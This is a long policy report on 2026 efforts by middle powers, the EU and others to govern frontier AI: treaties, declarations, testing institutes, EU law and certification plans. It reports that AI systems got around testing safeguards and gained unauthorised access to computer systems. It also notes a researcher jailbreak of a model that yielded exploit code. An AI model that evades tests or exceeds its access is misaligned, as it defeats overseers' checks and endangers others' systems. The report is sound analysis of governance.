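The treaty is not yet in force. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, and only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. It needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so it still needs four more, including at least three from member states. If all four came in December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

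The United States signed the treaty under the Biden administration but has not ratified it. A state that has signed but not ratified a treaty does not have to carry it out, and must only avoid defeating its purpose while deciding whether to ratify. Even if the United States did ratify, it could meet its obligations regarding its AI companies through voluntary measures.

Once the treaty is in force, countries that did not take part in the negotiations, such as China, India and Kenya, can join only if they are invited and every existing party consents. In the tuna dispute, WTO judges held that a body that admits countries this way is not open.

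### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The second text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), is much shorter. It appeared on 21 September, signed by leaders or foreign ministers from twenty states: Norway, Finland, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen also signed. The Call stayed open to leaders of other countries. France, Britain and Japan did not sign at the launch, but all three signed the Paris Declaration seven weeks later.

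The leaders explained that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. They made three requests.

1. **Companies** should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. **Governments and regional organisations** should develop and coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
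3. **UN member states** should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It would be able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI models cross certain thresholds of capability.

The Call creates no legal duties, even for its signatories. The first request is addressed to companies, which can promise to test their own models but can't make testing mandatory for their competitors. That would require a law, and the leaders did not commit to passing one. The second request applies to the signatories' own governments, but it has no deadline and names no body to write the common standards.

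The third request is the most ambitious, and much of it is undefined. To "enable verification" could mean sending inspectors into data centres or publishing a method that others can use. The leaders did not propose any thresholds or say who would measure them. An institution that convenes states has far less power than the High Authority for coal and steel, which could issue orders to companies.

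The leaders did not claim any of this authority for themselves. The Takshashila brief proposes small groups that set standards without approval from global institutions. These twenty states instead want all UN members to consider a new institution. Their proposal has a better claim to legitimacy on participation because other countries would have a say from the start. It also means waiting for the United States and China, or at least for a UN majority willing to go ahead without them.

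Countries could join the Call without giving up their ties to the United States or China because signing commits them to little. South Africa belongs to the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization, and Australia and Singapore were among the first signatories of the American Pax Silica. A treaty with inspections and penalties would probably attract fewer of the twenty.

### The Paris Declaration

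President Emmanuel Macron chaired a meeting of about fifty political leaders, company heads and researchers on 9 November 2026, most of whom joined by video. The Élysée published the result as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch government's website, Government.nl, calls it the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) and lists nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

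The lists changed quickly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists only six states, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but includes a tenth company, Sakana AI. It also names four research and civil society groups and says the declaration is open to new endorsements.

The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, to hold everyone involved in AI responsible according to their role, and to share information and warnings about serious incidents. The strength of these promises varies a good deal with their wording.

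| Subject | Who promises | What they promise | How the wording limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | All signatories | Publish findings in a standard format and build a shared public repository | Covers only "non-sensitive" findings |
| Safety standards | All signatories | Ensure strict compliance with rigorous standards | Covers standards that national authorities have set or recognised |
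| Outside testing | Developers | Disclose known risks and support independent evaluation | Evaluation only "where appropriate", and in line with existing arrangements |
| Shutdown | Developers | Install mechanisms to stop a model, including during training and internal use | Covers only operations within their control |
| Liability | Governments | None; they "recognize the need" for clear laws on large-scale damage, including across borders | No commitment to legislate |
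| Incidents | All signatories | Share information and develop early warning | They will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |
| Whistleblowers | Governments | Offer secure channels that protect people from retaliation | Covers concerns about systemic risks, on reasonable grounds |

The shutdown promise is the most concrete, and it covers models in training, which the Framework Convention mostly leaves out. It is less effective for open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who has downloaded a copy can run it and the developer cannot switch it off. The companies acknowledge that people can remove the safeguards from such models, but they do not promise any particular remedy.

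The French and Dutch versions list verification among the urgent priorities, while the Canadian one omits the word. The difference hardly matters in practice, because no version sets out a way to check whether a company has kept its promises.

#### Whose standards?

The signatories promise to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". The declaration therefore contains no safety standard of its own, and each government decides which standards its companies must meet. Parliaments keep control, much as Australia's does over the drug inspectors' guide. If the signatories later wrote a common test for hacking ability, each could recognise it and make it binding by law.

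Until then, nine states may each have a different standard, or none. The declaration also leaves open which country's authority is competent. For an American company with customers in France, it might be an American agency, a French one or both. If the company looks only to its home government, and that government requires nothing, the promise of strict compliance commits the company to nothing. French law could settle the matter for the French market.

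The declaration also lacks what safety researchers call a red line, such as a level of hacking ability at which a developer must stop training. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes the absence of shared risk limits and reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power. On the text alone, CeSIA is right, because the declaration sets no penalty even for a company that breaks every promise in it. Such a company would face bad publicity and perhaps awkward questions from the governments that also signed.

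#### Who stayed out

The United States did not sign, although its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, and no Chinese developer is on the list. Of the twenty states behind the Norwegian and Finnish Call, only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway were on the Dutch government's list the day after the meeting. Germany, Spain, Singapore and Kenya were among those missing. Some may have needed more time, but the Paris text is somewhat more demanding of governments than the Call was.

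Google has signed a different set of pledges, the Dumfries House Principles, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The ten principles, which became public in early December 2026, began with a meeting that King Charles III held in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that focuses on British and American relations, drafted them. These voluntary pledges by companies add to the number of developers with a public commitment, but because there are several such texts, a company can choose the one that suits it best.

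### The network of testing institutes

The Paris signatories expect some of the technical work to come from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which connects government bodies that test AI models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the Canadian AI Safety Institute. It grew out of the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), in which the EU and ten countries, including the United States, agreed to coordinate their research. The network began work that November as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and was later renamed. The United States was a founding member, so the network is another partial exception.

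The institutes compare their testing methods through joint exercises, in which several of them run similar tests on the same model, sometimes in different languages, and look at why the results differ. Suppose one institute finds that a model refuses 95 per cent of dangerous requests, and another finds 70 per cent. The model may behave differently in the second language, or the second institute may have graded the answers more strictly. Until the institutes know which explanation is right, lawmakers could not safely use either figure as a legal pass mark.

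The network is not based on a treaty and cannot require a company or a government to do anything. Institutes usually test unreleased models by agreement with the developer. The network resembles the drug inspectors' network in its early, informal years, but one large difference is that the inspectors already had a written guide and the legal power to enter factories in their own countries.

Smaller groups within the network can move faster. On 13 October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed an agreement between their institutes. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) describes plans to share information on the risks of frontier models, work together on technical standards, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. If the institutes came to trust each other's results, a developer might need only one set of tests for both countries. Neither government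 has promised this kind of mutual recognition in practice.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits each year. Their reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it, and do not cover military uses. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and campaign groups. The Assembly planned its first two meetings for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

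Neither body can set a binding standard or inspect a developer, but they have the widest participation of any of these arrangements because every UN member can take part in the dialogue. A small partnership could use the panel's findings to justify its rules to outsiders, who would have less reason to suspect that it had chosen the evidence to suit its own industry.

The UN Security Council, which also met on AI on 23 September 2026, can bind every member state, but the United States and China can each veto any binding standards there.

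### The American and Chinese talks

The two governments have also begun to talk to each other. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to the Chinese account, AI should always remain under human control.

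Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) points out that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Without a text, other governments cannot tell what either side has promised, and the two sides may understand the agreement differently.

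These talks have the opposite strengths and weaknesses to the Paris Declaration. The two governments have legal authority over most of the leading developers and could immediately order a company to open a model to inspectors. But no other countries take part, so Kenya or Norway would have to accept whatever safety level suited Washington and Beijing. A deal on military AI might also not cover a model that helps a criminal attack a hospital.

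### Can the others go ahead without them?

Supporters of the declarations can argue that binding rules usually need this kind of preparation. Before a country can ban unsafe models, officials have to agree on how to test them, what result counts as a failure and how to report an incident. The Paris signatories have promised to work on testing and incident reporting, but not on what counts as a failure. Once they have a common method, national laws can refer to it. The money-laundering Recommendations also spread worldwide without becoming a treaty.

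Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) observes that middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate, and urges Britain to help. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports that Britain wants to take international AI standards to the group.

Declarations can also replace action, which weakens this argument. The Paris Declaration builds on company commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit and an older G7 process, yet its signatories are still promising to establish a framework. The bodies that turned informal texts into real obligations had more tools for doing so. The Financial Action Task Force, for example, had detailed rules, scheduled reviews and a public list of failures. The Paris Declaration has no secretariat and no deadline for publishing a first common test.

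The opposing view is that nothing important will work without the United States and China. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, a Chatham House article from December, Krasodomski (2026) wants Britain to use its G20 presidency to secure global guardrails against loss of control over AI, but concludes that it needs both countries to take part.

There are good reasons to think so. Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, and only a developer's home government can force it to admit inspectors while a model is still in training. A trade ban also protects people less from dangerous AI than from dangerous medicines. Customs officers can protect Norwegians from a contaminated syrup by stopping it at the border, but an AI system that escapes its developer's control in California or Hangzhou could attack Norwegian computers over the internet, whether or not Norway had allowed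 its sale. Companies in a race may also believe that every month of extra testing helps a competitor who does none.

This is a strong case against relying on middle powers to prevent a loss of control, but a weaker one against the rest of their agenda. Nine countries need no one's permission to develop a reliable test, protect whistleblowers in their own territory and warn one another about an incident. They can also set conditions for companies that want to sell to them, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft evidently thought the Paris meeting worth attending even though the US government did not sign.

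Britain might do better to write a detailed standard with the other Paris signatories before going to the G20. The United States and China are both G20 members, and the group works by consensus, so either could remove anything it disliked from a draft. If they rejected the finished standard, the signatories could still put it into their own laws.

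## AI law outside the United States and China, and how much leverage it gives

The Paris Declaration holds companies to the safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, so its effect depends on what those authorities have put into law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys such law in the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including France, Japan, Kenya and Peru. By the paper's definition, none of the twenty is home to a frontier developer, so each must govern models built by companies elsewhere. The survey found plenty of guidance but little binding law, and almost none that requires developers to test their models.

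### What twenty jurisdictions have enacted

In June and July 2026, five researchers read the full text of laws, regulators' guidance, national strategies and bills. They counted a document if it defined general-purpose AI (models that can do many tasks, such as those behind chatbots) or a type of it, such as generative AI. They also counted it if its rules responded to risks specific to such models. Rules on losing control of an AI system, or on AI that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, always qualified.

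The researchers then extracted the sections of the 101 passing documents that dealt with four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, testing and verifying models, prohibiting and monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. For each section they recorded who had the duty, how firm the wording was and whether the document was binding. If a complete search on a subject found nothing, they recorded that too. The AI model Claude proposed most of the entries, a researcher checked each one against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the results for every jurisdiction.

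Of the 382 provisions they found, 85 (22 per cent) were in binding law. The EU had 26 of these and Brazil 18. Half of the twenty had no binding provisions of their own, including France and Germany, which rely on EU law. The number of provisions was a poor guide to their force. Britain had 44, of which 12 were binding. All 12 were in two statutes on online safety and crime, and none placed a duty on developers of general-purpose models. South Korea had only 16, but eight were binding and some applied to developers.

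Testing was the clearest example of an area with many provisions but little legal force. Of 136 provisions on testing and verification, only six were binding, and 90 involved self-assessment. Most named a type of test but not the result that would count as a failure. Eleven jurisdictions had a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office could act on what it found. If the UK's AI Security Institute found that a model gave useful help with a nerve agent, it could warn the developer and the government, but it could not order a change or delay the release.

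In their detailed findings, Schwab and colleagues count two of the twenty jurisdictions as imposing a binding evaluation duty on model developers, the EU and South Korea, the latter through Article 30 of its AI law. Their summary, however, states that no jurisdiction outside the EU does so. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would add more such duties, but none had passed by the end of July. Two Chilean experts expected their country's bill, which resembles the EU's law, to go no further in its present form.

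The 22 per cent figure probably understates the pressure on companies. The researchers coded what documents require, not what happens in practice, and a Japanese expert told them that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". A bank in the United Arab Emirates risks its licence if it ignores the central bank's guidance on AI, although the guidance is not formally law. The figure also weights trivial and important sections equally.

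The comparison between jurisdictions has other limits. The researchers acknowledge that building their categories partly from EU law helped the EU score well. They left out defence and national security, where some of the strictest rules may be secret. They chose jurisdictions for regional spread and for the languages the team could read, so the percentages do not describe middle powers in general.

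### What the EU requires of a model's developer

The EU AI Act of 2024 places some duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, such as publishing a summary of its training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations of computing, though the developer can argue that its model is an exception. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must:

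- evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks it poses;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model against cyberattack and theft.

The developer can do the testing itself, because the Act does not require an outside evaluator. But the AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand information, run its own evaluation, and order a developer to reduce a risk or take the model off the EU market. Under Article 101, the Commission can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €50 billion would risk a fine of up to €1.5 billion. The better-known ceiling of 7 per cent applies to banned uses of AI.

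The Act leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Nearly 1,000 companies, experts, officials and campaign groups helped to develop it, according to Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs the safety and security chapter has to write a report on each model for the AI Office. The report covers, among other things, how the company evaluated the model, the conditions under which testers attacked it, and how the company would report an incident (Christoph, 2026, *The EU's Real AI Leverage*).

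Signing the code is voluntary. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) explains that a company that does not sign must still obey the Act but can show compliance in another way. Signing does not create a legal presumption that a company has complied. Only an official European standard would do that, and Schwab and colleagues found that none yet existed for general-purpose models.

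The model duties have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which postponed separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but left the model duties in force. The package also removed the Commission's power to make a code valid for the whole industry, so the most detailed safety rules apply only to companies that sign up to them. The law firm Slaughter and May says many of the issues that matter most to model providers remain unclear.

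South Korea's law shows how hard it would be to merge such systems. Its threshold is 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the EU's, and a model must also meet conditions on how advanced it is and how severe its risks are. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the EU's stricter duties but outside the Korean ones. The EU and South Korea would have to agree on which models to assess before either could rely on the other's assessments.

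### Does EU law change what developers do elsewhere?

Supporters of the Act hoped for a "Brussels effect", in which EU rules spread without a treaty. Rules can spread this way because other governments copy them, or because companies find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to run two systems. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tentatively expected both to happen with parts of the law, which was then still a proposal.

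Few governments have copied the EU's AI Act so far. CEPA, a Washington think tank, named Peru as an exception but noted that analysts had warned its AI laws lacked the oversight to work. Across the twenty jurisdictions they studied, Schwab and colleagues found that other governments had borrowed the Act's category of high-risk uses more readily than its category of general-purpose models, which none had adopted by name. In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Crum (2025) thinks the Act's influence abroad fits a looser pattern, in which governments pursue similar aims by different means and learn from one another's results.

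It is harder to establish whether companies apply the rules worldwide. In an April 2026 article summarised by Schwab and colleagues, Christoph argued that they can often avoid doing so. To comply with the EU's data-protection law, companies rebuilt the systems that collect and store personal data, and then had no economic reason to keep a weaker system for other markets. An AI developer, by contrast, can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork. Building the model is the main expense, so writing a full report for Europe and a short one for other markets adds little. Christoph makes an exception for the most capable models, because the EU may eventually require changes to the model itself.

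Iradukunda, of the ILINA Program, took the opposite view in 2025, arguing that the Code's safety measures apply to the model rather than the product built around it. On this view, a signatory would have to maintain a different model for each market to avoid applying the measures worldwide, so the Code becomes its global minimum standard.

Both arguments are right about some of the duties.

| What the EU asks for | Can a developer confine it to Europe? |
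|---|---|
| Reports and disclosures | Yes, at little cost |
| Filters that block dangerous requests | Yes, if it can tell where users are |
| Changes to how the model is trained | Only by maintaining a second version |
| Protection of the model against theft | Hardly, because a stolen copy works anywhere |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | It can limit who sees the results, but it will know them itself |

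Filters are a bigger problem for Iradukunda's case than paperwork is, because they are among the main safeguards on current models. In June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of trusted partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block risky requests. If a company can vary its safeguards by customer, it can probably vary them by region too. Researchers could test the EU's influence directly by sending the same dangerous requests to one model from inside and outside Europe and comparing the answers.

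The paperwork could still spread beyond Europe if other regulators used it. Christoph points out that a compliance team can write its report for Europe alone or in a form that other regulators can interpret and accept. If Canada and Japan agreed to accept the EU report, the developer would have a reason to write it for all three, and all three governments would learn more about the model.

### Leicht's case for governing deployment

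Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that middle powers should largely stop trying to influence how frontier developers build their models. He accepts that a condition for entering a vital market can amount to regulating development, because making separate products for different markets is impractical. But he thinks the US government will not let such conditions seriously burden developers. If an EU rule did, the developer could ask Washington for help and use its own economic weight as well.

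Leicht thinks the EU's data-protection law succeeded partly because few politicians were paying attention, so officials could introduce the rules quietly and companies had adapted before opposition grew. Every government is now paying attention to AI, and the American administration watches closely for foreign rules that affect American companies. Leicht concludes that "the heyday of governing the US from outside its borders is over".

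He also thinks the attempt does harm, because American opponents of safety rules can dismiss them as European imports, and governments elsewhere come to distrust advisers who want them to use their limited influence on a global cause. He would rather see safety advocates help middle powers protect their economies and defend themselves against criminals and terrorists who use AI. If AI takes over much of a country's work and the profits go to American companies, the US government could tax those companies to support people who lost their jobs, but that country's government could not.

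Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adopting frontier AI in their governments and economies. In an interview with Tom Reed for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Leicht went further and proposed that allied democracies build their own frontier models, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. He allows that countries in a stronger position might one day affect how others develop AI.

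Schwab and colleagues answer that most of the twenty jurisdictions have already done what he recommends. These jurisdictions' rules mainly cover how public bodies buy AI, how banks use it and what online platforms carry. The researchers do not regard this as a failure to regulate models, since governments may have chosen a different target on purpose. But they think his account neglects an opportunity, because many of these governments already have institutes that can test a model, and each could give its institute legal powers without waiting for an international agreement.

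That reply shows what governments could enact, but the dispute is about whether they could enforce it against American opposition. A British law could let the AI Security Institute block a dangerous model from the British market. The study has no evidence on whether a British minister would use that power if Washington threatened tariffs in return.

Leicht's case is also weaker against rules that are easy for developers to follow. He calls the Code's safety chapter a very effective tool and expects trouble only when a rule becomes burdensome. Requirements to report incidents or summarize test results may never become burdensome. He doubts that such reports add enough to what California already requires to justify the effort, but California's law does not give a regulator in Brussels or Seoul the power to question a developer. The EU may therefore be able to obtain information from American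 companies long before it can make one withdraw a model.

### How the United States switched off a model for everyone

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Other governments lack this power. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department.

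Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic later said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same and that the technique did not unlock Mythos's more dangerous abilities. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law, and said the government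 had not followed such a process. This account comes from a company with an obvious interest in the matter, and the government published much less of its reasoning.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned at first only to a set of American organisations. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though the classifier also blocked harmless requests more often. The company promised to give the US government earlier access to important new models to test before release, to share information quickly about ways around its safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for joint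 research.

Washington thus obtained from Anthropic, in 18 days, a promise of early access and a change to a model's safeguards. OpenAI also came under pressure. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that it was asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

Other countries had no part in the decision. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but British users lost the model along with everyone else. A hospital or bank that had built its systems around Fable would have had to find a replacement that evening. The AI Office can order a model off the EU market, but it cannot switch one off in America or keep one running in Europe against an American order. A government that depends on American models therefore has to consider, before enforcing a rule against their developers, that the US government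 could respond by restricting access.

Pressure can also come earlier, when a partnership is still recruiting members. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a draft State Department letter that Reuters reported on in August. Under the draft, governments could not combine membership of Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. China's AI organisation was the likely target, but the wording could also cover a partnership of middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

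Chatham House advises countries that align with one AI superpower to put the terms into a bilateral agreement where they can, and to keep the option to withdraw. An agreement could, for example, require notice before a shutdown, though a government that believed its security was at risk might ignore that requirement.

Middle powers also have leverage through the hardware they supply. The American AI industry needs chip-making machines from Europe, memory from South Korea, and materials and equipment from Japan. Leicht acknowledges this leverage is real but thinks using it would be "economically suicidal", and Brookings also advises against treating it as a weapon. It may be most useful as a reason for both sides to show restraint.

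### Buying together

Governments are also large customers. Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others make binding, reciprocal commitments to buy AI from one another's companies for public services and critical infrastructure. A Korean company with a guaranteed order from European railways could borrow against that order to expand. It would also gain the real-world data it needs to improve its product.

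The plan concentrates on AI for machines and industry, where American companies are less dominant than in chatbots. China is already strong there, with 54 per cent of the world's industrial-robot installations in 2024. Brookings therefore suggests not competing on price and instead looking for buyers, such as hospitals, power grids and ports, that care more about security and which country's law governs the supplier.

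A partnership could use the same purchasing power to support a safety standard. Japan already does something similar alone, through a procurement guideline of June 2026 that requires suppliers of generative AI to pass checks before release and again after a major update. The guideline is not a law, and a company can avoid it by not selling to the government. If ten governments wrote the same test into their contracts, a developer that refused it would lose much more business, and each contract would bind the company that signed it to the standard.

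Such a condition would be easier to defend if it applied to every supplier. Schwab and colleagues cite Leicht, who distinguishes between asking suppliers for evidence, wherever they built the model, and favouring domestic suppliers, which he regards as a step towards protectionism. The Brookings plan is closer to favouring domestic suppliers. It could also conflict with the WTO's Agreement on Government Procurement, which only some WTO members have joined. Under it, the EU, Japan, South Korea and the United States have opened many public contracts to one another's companies.

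Money is another obstacle. Brookings estimates that a credible effort would take several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds could provide only tens of billions. Even with enough money, the members would still depend on American chips. Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI for robots and industry, plans to run on about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia. Brookings suggests joint stockpiles of chips and open-weight models, which would keep essential services running for a time if Washington restricted supply. Adding a safety test to contracts for things the governments already buy would take far less money.

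## A proposal to certify countries for AI safety

A safety test in a purchasing contract covers only what a government buys for itself. Certifying countries is a more ambitious plan, meant to keep unsafe AI out of whole markets. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization to audit how each state oversees its AI developers. Member states would ban AI imports from any state the organization had not certified. The plan leaves out military AI, where Trager and colleagues expected slower progress.

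### From a national licence to an import ban

The organisation would write minimum standards together with national regulators and companies, and each state would put them into its own law. In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, the law requires three kinds of licence:

- **for models** that need more than a certain amount of computing, such as 10²⁴ operations in training;
- **for companies** that train such models, which would have to show that their systems are secure;
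- **for data centres** with more than about 1,000 specialised chips, which could not serve unlicensed companies or projects.

Suppose a company in South Korea wants to train a large model. It first sends the Korean regulator a description of the data, the training method and the hardware. The company or an outside tester evaluates the risks, and the regulator sets conditions for access to the finished model and for its protection against theft. The international auditors examine whether South Korea has adopted the standards and whether its regulator can enforce them, but they do not test the model themselves. The FATF's assessors similarly look at results as well as laws.

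If South Korea fails the audit, the members stop importing its AI products and goods made elsewhere with Korean AI in their supply chains. They can also refuse to sell it chips and other inputs. Trager and colleagues suggest making these bans a condition of certification, so that a member that kept trading with an uncertified state would lose its own certificate. Each government would normally rather leave others to punish a rule-breaker, but this condition would make punishment the default.

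The stricter version is harder to launch, and if one large market left, others could drop the bans too. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months' notice for leaving an agreement that caps training. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so a member could leave in time to respond to an outsider that was catching up.

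Trager and colleagues cite research by Hoffman and others that found treaties enforced through trade or financial penalties are the most likely to achieve their aims. But governments may attach such penalties mainly to agreements they already want to succeed, so the penalties may explain only part of these treaties' success.

The supply-chain rule would be very hard to enforce. A customs officer in Oslo cannot tell whether an engineer in Vietnam used an uncertified model to design a pump. The importer would have to rely on the supplier's word, as the buyers of the poisoned glycerine did. So many companies now use AI that the rule, read literally, would cover a large share of manufactured goods. A workable version would probably cover AI models and services but not goods designed with them.

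### Why certify states?

The plan has national regulators inspect AI companies mainly to protect secrets. An inspector who can judge a frontier model will learn things that competitors and foreign governments want to know, such as its algorithms. The US government would be very unlikely to admit an international team with Chinese members to an American laboratory, and the Chinese government would object to Americans inspecting a Chinese one. American officials would instead inspect American companies and pass on only what the international auditors need to judge the regulator. A national regulator can also fine a company or withdraw its licence, which the international body could not do.

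Smaller states could ask the organisation to monitor their companies. This would cost less than running their own specialised agency, and other countries might trust the result more.

A home regulator may be lenient with an industry that its government wants to grow, a weakness familiar from Indian drug inspection and ship registries. An audit is meant to detect this, but the plan is designed to keep some of the evidence from the auditors.

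Trager and colleagues borrowed much of the design from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, audits how governments oversee their airlines and publishes the results, but leaves enforcement to national authorities. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. It assesses the country's regulator rather than individual airlines. China and the EU have related rules. ICAO also helps countries that fail. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, ICAO staff and experts from four countries trained officials there. In shipping, the International Maritime Organization similarly audits states, while port authorities detain ships.

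The number of civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better engines and navigation must explain much of this, so the figures do not show how much the audits contributed. Aviation also had the advantage that the great powers wanted much the same thing. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that these powers' interests in AI diverge and that some governments might use AI audits to learn about a rival's companies. They are therefore unsure whether the organisation should belong to the UN, and also consider an independent non-profit body and a public-private partnership, perhaps with board seats reserved for the states with the most advanced AI.

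### If only middle powers join

Certifying states no longer makes sense if the United States and China do not join. Neither government would have asked for an audit, so the members would have to ban every American and Chinese model on the first day, including models from developers that were willing to pass every test. The members would have no frontier developer of their own to replace the banned models.

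The partnership would therefore have to certify developers or individual models, as European rules allow for drug factories outside the EU. An American company could apply even if its government refused to take part. But foreign inspectors would then need the evidence that Trager and colleagues wanted to leave with the home regulator.

Trager and colleagues also considered a club of like-minded states. They expected it to start faster and share information more freely, but to have less legitimacy and less influence over other states. They still recommended exploring it alongside the global plan, partly because the prospect of a club might persuade more countries to reach a broad agreement.

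More recent proposals start with the middle powers. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Franklin (2026) wants them to set mandatory rules for every model that operates in their territory, particularly on transparency and incident reporting. The rules would spread because companies want to sell there. Franklin hopes China would accept some common safeguards and that a later American administration might follow.

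At a June 2026 meeting in Ottawa, experts discussed an authority over AI companies that would be separate from both superpowers, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. One adviser said "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development, and gave this as a reason to build a coalition first. The same week, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a coalition led by the United States, and Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one.

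The most far-reaching of these plans is *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a summary of a proposed treaty. The treaty aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all intellectual tasks. Members would restrict imports of AI services from non-members and exports of AI hardware and software to them. As a non-member's research became more dangerous, the penalties would rise in fixed steps from tighter controls to complete economic isolation. Members would take each step together, so that none of them would face retaliation alone.

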